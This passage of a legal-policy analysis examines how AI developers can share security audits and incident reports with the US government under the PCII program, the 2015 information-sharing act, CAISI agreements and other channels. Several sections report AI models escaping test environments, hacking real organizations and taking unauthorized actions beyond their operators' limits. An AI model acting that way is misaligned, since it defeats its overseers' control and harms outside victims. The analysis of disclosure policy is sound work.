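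The state may also pass reports to the federal government after considering the risks to trade secrets and cybersecurity. California's exemption does not bind a federal agency that answers a FOIA request. A copy from the state would probably lack an express statement, so the developer would have to rely on Exemption 4 or another ordinary exemption.

Sending the report only to CISA would not meet California's reporting requirement. The state's Office of Emergency Services may accept compliance with a federal law or guidance document instead, but only if it has designated one with reporting requirements at least substantially equivalent to the state's. The PCII program has no reporting requirements, so it is very unlikely to qualify.

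California also requires the largest developers to publish a framework that describes, among other things, how they protect unreleased weights. They may redact details to protect their cybersecurity, but they must keep the full version for five years. The published part is not CII. A developer could voluntarily submit the full version to CISA, but a plaintiff would know it existed and could ask the developer for it.

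### The bills before Congress

Congress could add federal duties but has not passed any. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported in September that none of the eleven had reached the House floor. One of the bills would require developers of advanced AI to report incidents and undergo outside audits.

Three more ambitious proposals existed by early December, according to Hashim and colleagues. Representative Lori Trahan has revised the FRONTIER Act, which *The FRONTIER Act Explained* (Restrepo, 2026) identified in July as H.R. 9925. Senator Adam Schiff has introduced the MONITOR Act, and three House members have published a draft of the SAFE AI Act. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws, so duties under California law would continue.

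Since the regulator would be in Commerce, its demands would not be compulsion by DHS. A developer could therefore give the regulator a required security report and volunteer a copy to CISA, but the regulator's copy would have only the protection that the new law or FOIA gave it. The same reasoning applies to reports by the outside safety auditors that the White House's AI task force wants frontier developers to hire by December 31. If a report covers the security of a critical system, the developer can volunteer it to CISA, even though the developer commissioned the audit under White House pressure.

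The MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The CII Act's definition of "voluntary" excludes information submitted or "relied upon as a basis for making licensing or permitting determinations", and this exclusion names no particular agency. If a developer gave its weight-security audit to the Commerce regulator to get a model approved, the audit would seem to lose protection under the CII Act's wording, even for the copy in CISA's files.

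DHS's rule would protect the audit because it counts only decisions by DHS, but a judge could reject that reading. If Congress creates a licensing system for AI, it could settle the question by adding a sentence to the same bill. Without that sentence, the companies whose models are most closely regulated might have the weakest claim to the program's protection.

The SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for harm that their models' unintended actions cause to others. The CII Act would not restrict the use of what the evaluators observed, because their observations would not be a submission to DHS. The new liability would give someone like the hospital a stronger reason to sue, and would give the developer a stronger reason to claim that its report on the escape was PCII.

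### Outcomes by case

The table assumes that the developer's main systems pass the critical-infrastructure test. "Text" means the answer comes fairly directly from the Act, the rule or another law. "Inference" means the answer depends on an argument a court could reject.

| Disclosure | Likely outcome | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Audit sent to CISA, then a FOIA request | CISA withholds it | Text |
| The same audit in a shareholder suit | Shareholders can't directly use CISA's copy, but may get the company's | Text for CISA's copy; inference for the company's |
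| The same audit in a criminal inquiry | Prosecutors can use it | Text |
| Slides shown to investors during a share sale, with a copy to CISA | No protection in a securities suit | Text |
| Intrusion logs given only to the FBI, the NSA or CAISI | Outside the Act, unless a designee receives them | Text |
| The same logs also sent to the Program Office | CISA's copy is protected; the others are not | Text for CISA's copy; inference for the others |
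| Incident report that CIRCIA requires, once its rule takes effect | Not PCII, but CIRCIA protects it | Text for CIRCIA's protections; inference that developers are covered |
| Flaw found in another company's water-plant software | Protected if sent to the Program Office | Inference |
| Cryptographic weaknesses | Protected only if DHS received them from the companies and they count as CII | Text on who must receive them; inference that they are CII |
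| Security part of a report on a model's escape | Protected | Inference |
| Safety part of the same report | Protected only where it explains the security part | Text for the test; inference for where the line falls |
| Copy of a California incident report sent to CISA | CISA's copy is protected so far as it is CII; the duty to California remains | Text |
| Audit used to obtain a federal license, if the MONITOR Act passes | Protected under DHS's rule, but probably not under the Act | Inference |

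## The other channels open to AI companies and proposals to widen this one

A developer can take a security problem to the government without using the PCII program, and for many problems it should. In May 2026 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), CAISI's parent agency, held a workshop on how frontier developers tell others about risks. NIST's slides, *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), describe information sharing as a continuing exchange among developers, researchers, governments and civil society, and incident reporting as a formal notice to a designated government body.

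The PCII program is an awkward fit for companies that want an exchange with CISA, which has no duty to answer submissions, and for officials who want a complete record of incidents, since submission is voluntary. It best suits a company that has written something long and candid and worries about who will read it later.

### Sharing signs of an attack under the 2015 Act

The closest alternative is the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 (the 2015 Act), which protects companies that share "cyber threat indicators" with the government or each other. An indicator is information needed to describe or identify a threat, such as the address of a server that an intruder used. Any company can use the 2015 Act, so an AI developer doesn't have to argue that it is critical infrastructure, which is the point on which its PCII submission is most likely to fail.

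The company in the opening example could report its forgotten account this way, because indicators include security vulnerabilities. But much of its audit would not qualify. For example, the testers' explanation of why nobody had closed the account isn't necessary to describe a threat, though an analyst might need it to judge how likely a theft is. The company would also have to remove personal information that it knows isn't directly related to the threat.

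The 2015 Act exempts indicators that a company gives the government from FOIA and state records laws. Officials can't use them to regulate a company's lawful activities, although they may draw on them when writing cybersecurity rules. The Act also blocks suits over the sharing itself, such as a customer's complaint that the logs contained its data, but a company that shares with the government generally has to go through CISA's system to get this immunity. The Act doesn't block a suit over the security weakness or stop the plaintiff from using the indicator as evidence. The CII Act restricts the use of submitted information as evidence but gives no immunity for sharing it.

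The 2015 Act also has an antitrust exemption, which Senator Bennett wanted in 2001 but Congress left out of the CII Act. One developer can therefore warn a rival about a phishing campaign within minutes, whereas a PCII submission goes only to the government.

The 2015 Act's main weakness is that it keeps expiring. Its original ten-year term ended in September 2025, and Congress has since alternated between short renewals and lapses. *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported in September that the latest renewal lasts until December 11, 2026.

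Thirty-five business groups asked Congress on November 1 to put a ten-year renewal of the information-sharing law in the annual defense bill (Starks, 2026, *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law*). The House version of the bill has one, but the Senate version doesn't. The administration's senior cyber officials want a simple extension. Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the Senate's homeland security committee, insists on adding limits on past CISA practices that he says threaten free speech. Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026) described the same deadlock in October.

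Information that a company shared before a lapse keeps its protection under the 2015 Act's terms, but a company that shares during a lapse can't rely on the Act. The CII Act has no expiry date, which is an advantage for a developer that has to write a reporting procedure and train its staff to follow it.

### Whether legal protection brings information in

The business groups told Congress that defenders' speed depends on the legal certainty that the 2015 Act provides. CISA's experience gives this argument only weak support. The agency runs a free service under the Act, Automated Indicator Sharing, that passes indicators directly between computers. The DHS inspector general found in 2025 that the number of users had fallen 65% from its 2020 peak, although the legal protections had not changed.

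The finding suggests that a company that feels legally safe will still stop sharing if it gets little in return. It doesn't show that the protections are useless, because even fewer companies might have joined without them, and some users may have moved to private exchanges, which the 2015 Act also protects.

*Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025), a RAND report, describes similar complaints from interviewees, who said that government information was sometimes irrelevant or impossible to act on and that the number of agencies to deal with was confusing. One industry expert wanted fewer technical details, which companies can often get for themselves, and more assessments that would help executives decide what to spend on security. The notes for these complaints cite older studies and interviews from a single day in March 2025, so they are weak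 evidence about AI developers in particular, but they match what GAO heard about the PCII program in 2006.

Mitch and colleagues also sketch an exchange that would give developers a better reason to take part. An intelligence agency learns of a phishing campaign against AI companies and writes a "tearline", a version of its report without the sensitive sources. A lead agency passes this to the companies, which search their systems and report back even if they find nothing. The lead agency removes the companies' names and sends the results to the intelligence agency, which can then give more detail to the companies that were attacked.

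PCII protection could help when the companies report back, but it can't supply the tearline that makes the rest of this exchange worthwhile.

### CAISI, the intelligence agencies and a promise of confidentiality

CAISI already works with developers. The Department of Commerce announced its first testing agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in August 2024. The agreements let government researchers test new models before and after release. Commerce does not appear to have published them, so outsiders can't tell what confidentiality terms the companies obtained. Federal guidance from October 2026 calls CAISI the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI.

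A contract between a developer and CAISI can't stop a shareholder from demanding documents in court. It can help the developer under FOIA, because a written assurance of privacy strengthens a claim to Exemption 4. The developer would have stronger protection under a cooperative research and development agreement, a standard contract between federal laboratories and companies. A separate statute forbids the laboratory to disclose confidential business information it obtains from the company under such an agreement. No comparable rule limits how a regulator may use the information.

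For a company worried about foreign spies, the intelligence agencies have the most to offer. Mitch and colleagues recommend giving some of the developers' staff security clearances, or writing more tearlines. Clearances allow a fuller discussion, but only in a secured room, and an employee who learns something there may be unable to tell the engineers who have to fix the problem. Google already handles classified data, but newer AI companies may not have the facilities to do so.

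The NSA can also keep a company's secrets from FOIA requesters better than most agencies can, because a 1959 law excuses it from disclosing information about its activities. In January 2010 Google announced that intruders in China had attacked it, and newspapers reported that the company had turned to the NSA for help. A privacy group requested the agency's communications with Google. The NSA refused even to say whether it had any, and the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., upheld the refusal in *Electronic Privacy Information Center v. National Security Agency* (2012).

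This secrecy covers the government's records. An audit in a company's own files does not become classified because an NSA analyst has read a copy, and a plaintiff can still ask the company for it.

Finally, a company can mark a document confidential and get the agency's written promise to keep it confidential before sending it. This works with any agency and takes an afternoon, but it offers little protection outside FOIA.

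| Channel | What it covers | Who receives it | FOIA | Civil suits | Regulators | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PCII | Security of critical infrastructure and protected systems | DHS or a designee | Exempt | No direct use of the submission; the company's own copy is in dispute | No use for "collateral" regulation without consent | Protection on receipt, but slow to reach other agencies |
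| 2015 Act (expires December 11) | Threat indicators and defensive measures | Any agency, but usually CISA's system for immunity | Exempt | No suit over the sharing; no bar on evidence | No regulation of lawful activities, but may inform cybersecurity rules | Seconds, if automated |
| CAISI agreement | Mainly models and test results | CAISI | Exemption 4; stronger under a research agreement | No protection | Terms not public | Slow to negotiate, then quick |
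| Intelligence agencies | Foreign threats and intrusions | The NSA and others | Very strong | Government records are hard to get; the company's are not | No general bar | Quick for staff who already have clearances |
| Ordinary confidentiality | Any private business information | Any agency | Exemption 4 | No protection | No protection | Immediate |

Of these five channels, only the PCII program restricts what a plaintiff can do with the document itself, so it is worth considering for an audit that would look very bad to a jury. During an intrusion, sharing information under the 2015 Act and calling the FBI or the NSA are both faster. A company that only wants CAISI to test a model has little reason to use the PCII program.

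### Whether AI developers already use the program

Outsiders have almost no way to tell whether AI developers use the PCII program. The Act protects submitters' identities as well as their information, so CISA would need AI companies' consent to publish a list of those that had made submissions. The government's accounts of submissions are also too old to help. GAO's examples date from 2006, and DHS's statement that all 16 sectors had used the program dates from 2016, years before ChatGPT.

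A developer could announce that it had submitted an audit without revealing the audit's contents. CISA could also publish a count of submissions for each sector. But a count for frontier AI developers alone might identify them, because there are so few.

Developers have mostly asked publicly for other things. Mitch and colleagues cite Anthropic's request in March 2025 for classified and unclassified channels that would create "systematic collaboration between frontier AI companies and intelligence community agencies". Anthropic also asked for faster security clearances. Both requests are about getting information from the government, which the PCII program does not guarantee, though neither shows that the company is unconcerned about lawsuits.

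### What RAND and the October guidance recommend

The information-sharing part of RAND's 2025 report does not mention the PCII program. It advises the government to check whether its existing platforms meet developers' needs before building new ones. As examples, it lists four federal sharing bodies run by the NSA, CISA, the FBI and the Department of Defense. Its main legal proposal is to amend the 2015 Act so that it clearly covers AI developers and flaws specific to AI systems.

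The first half of that proposal would mostly offer reassurance, since the 2015 Act already applies to private companies in general. The second half could matter more, because if a developer finds a way to make a model ignore its safeguards, its lawyers may wonder whether that counts as a security vulnerability under the statute. Congress could remove the doubt, but only by adding another issue to a renewal that has been stuck for over a year.

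In October 2026 CISA, the NSA and NIST's CAISI advised developers on what to do when a model escapes its operators' control. Their *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) lists ten voluntary practices, the ninth of which is to notify the government. Johnson (2026) reports in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* that the agencies acted after a summer in which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and others disclosed that their models had left test environments and hacked real organizations and websites.

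Johnson's news story mentions no protected channel for these notifications, though it could easily have left out such a detail. Either way, voluntary guidance can't create an exemption from FOIA or a limit on lawsuits. A developer that follows the ninth practice gets only the protection that some other law gives to disclosures made to the office it notifies.

Some reports would fall outside the CII Act even if the developer sent them to the Program Office. Guidance from NIST, NSA and CISA concerns "SI control incidents" (the government now prefers "super intelligence", or SI, to "AI"), in which an AI system takes significant actions that nobody told it to take and that break its operator's limits. The agencies distinguish these from cybersecurity incidents, where the important fact is which system was attacked. A model that makes unauthorized payments might cause a control incident without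 breaking into anything. A report of those payments probably wouldn't be CII unless the payments threatened a critical system.

The guidance also covers near-misses, events that could have led to an incident but did not. Developers might find these easier to report candidly because nobody was harmed. If a near-miss exposed a gap in the defenses of a protected system, the Act should cover the report, since CII includes information about a system's ability to resist an attack.

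### What officials could do under existing law

The program manager could make the program more useful to AI developers without action by Congress. The most direct step would be to create a categorical inclusion, under which a defined type of information about the security of model weights would count as validated on receipt. It might cover security audits, penetration tests and intrusion records for the systems that hold any model a critical facility depends on.

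A category covering every AI developer's weights would be simpler, but it would include unreleased models that nobody relies on yet, and a court could well decide that it went beyond the Act. The narrower version would be much easier to defend, though it would leave out some of the models that thieves most want.

The manager could also appoint a designee at CAISI, so that developers could get protection through people they already deal with. CSET has suggested that a body such as CAISI could receive sensitive reports about frontier AI and pass them to an agency like DHS that is equipped to protect them. The CII Act would cover that arrangement only if CAISI had a designee, because otherwise DHS would receive the report from another agency rather than the company.

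Developers might hesitate to submit information if Congress also put an AI regulator in Commerce, as the three major bills propose. The PCII rule would restrict the regulator's use of submissions, but a company would reasonably ask who else in the department could read them.

The president could also designate AI as a sector without legislation, though that wouldn't change the Act's definitions.

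An easier step would be for CISA to clarify its website, which appears to contradict the PCII rule on the copy that a company keeps. A developer deciding whether to submit an audit needs to know which of the two CISA would defend in court.

### What only Congress could change

Only Congress could extend the CII Act's protection to information that companies give directly to the FBI, the NSA or Commerce. It could add those agencies to the definition of a "covered Federal agency", which now includes only DHS. The House rejected an extension beyond DHS in 2002. The change would help most during an intrusion, because a company could send its logs to the FBI first without leaving the FBI's copy unprotected.

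The Act treats a submission as voluntary if the covered agency that receives it has not used legal power to compel it. Making Commerce a covered agency would therefore protect what developers volunteered to CAISI, but not the reports that a new regulator in Commerce demanded. Congress would have to write separate protections for those reports, as it did for the incident reports that CISA will require.

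Adding agencies would also create more copies of documents that explain how to steal a model. The idle accounts that inspectors found at DHS suggest that even one agency is hard to police. A bill that added agencies should at least hold them to stricter storage rules than the current program's.

Alternatively, Congress could add frontier model weights, and the systems that hold them, to the definition of a protected system. This would settle whether theft alone is enough. It would also extend the program from infrastructure that the country depends on to technology that is dangerous in the wrong hands, a different purpose that should be debated separately.

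### The case against more secrecy

Any of these changes would let AI companies tell the government more without telling the public. CSET acknowledges that incidents and advanced capabilities may need careful handling, but argues there are strong reasons to disclose even fairly sensitive information. Outside groups can't respond to a danger they don't know about, and excessive government secrecy could create mistrust abroad.

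According to Johnson, many researchers at the companies thought that hundreds or even thousands of escapes similar to the summer's might have happened. If a developer had reported fifty of them to CISA as PCII and published nothing, a reporter who requested the records would have received nothing, and any public warning would have had to conceal the developer's identity.

Supporters can reply that the Act restricts the government's copy and leaves the company free to publish its own. It also doesn't excuse a company from a report that another law requires. The October guidance lists notifying the government and sharing information publicly as separate practices, so a company that does only the first hasn't followed all of the advice. Bennett's 2002 reply still has some force: the public loses nothing when a company that would otherwise tell nobody tells CISA in confidence.

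That last argument is good for a security audit, which a sensible company would never publish, but much weaker for an account of a model that broke into someone else's server. Companies disclosed such incidents in 2026 under pressure from victims, journalists and Congress. An approved confidential channel could make it easier for the next company to resist that pressure by saying it has already told the proper authorities.

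Secrecy could also limit the government. Officials who learned from PCII that every major developer had the same serious weakness would have trouble using that knowledge to write a security standard, because DHS's guidance bars the use of PCII in rule-making. Mitch and colleagues rated four approaches on the level of security they achieve, with self-regulation supported by voluntary government help the weakest and government-enforced standards the strongest. If they are right, adopting protected sharing instead of standards would do harm.

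A narrow category would meet part of the objection. The program manager can set procedures for information in a categorical inclusion, and could use them to keep safety evaluations in a separate document outside the category. CISA could also ask each developer for a short public summary of any incident that affected outsiders. CISA couldn't compel the summary, because a company that refused could still submit its report in the ordinary way, but that company would have to wait for an official to decide whether the report qualified.
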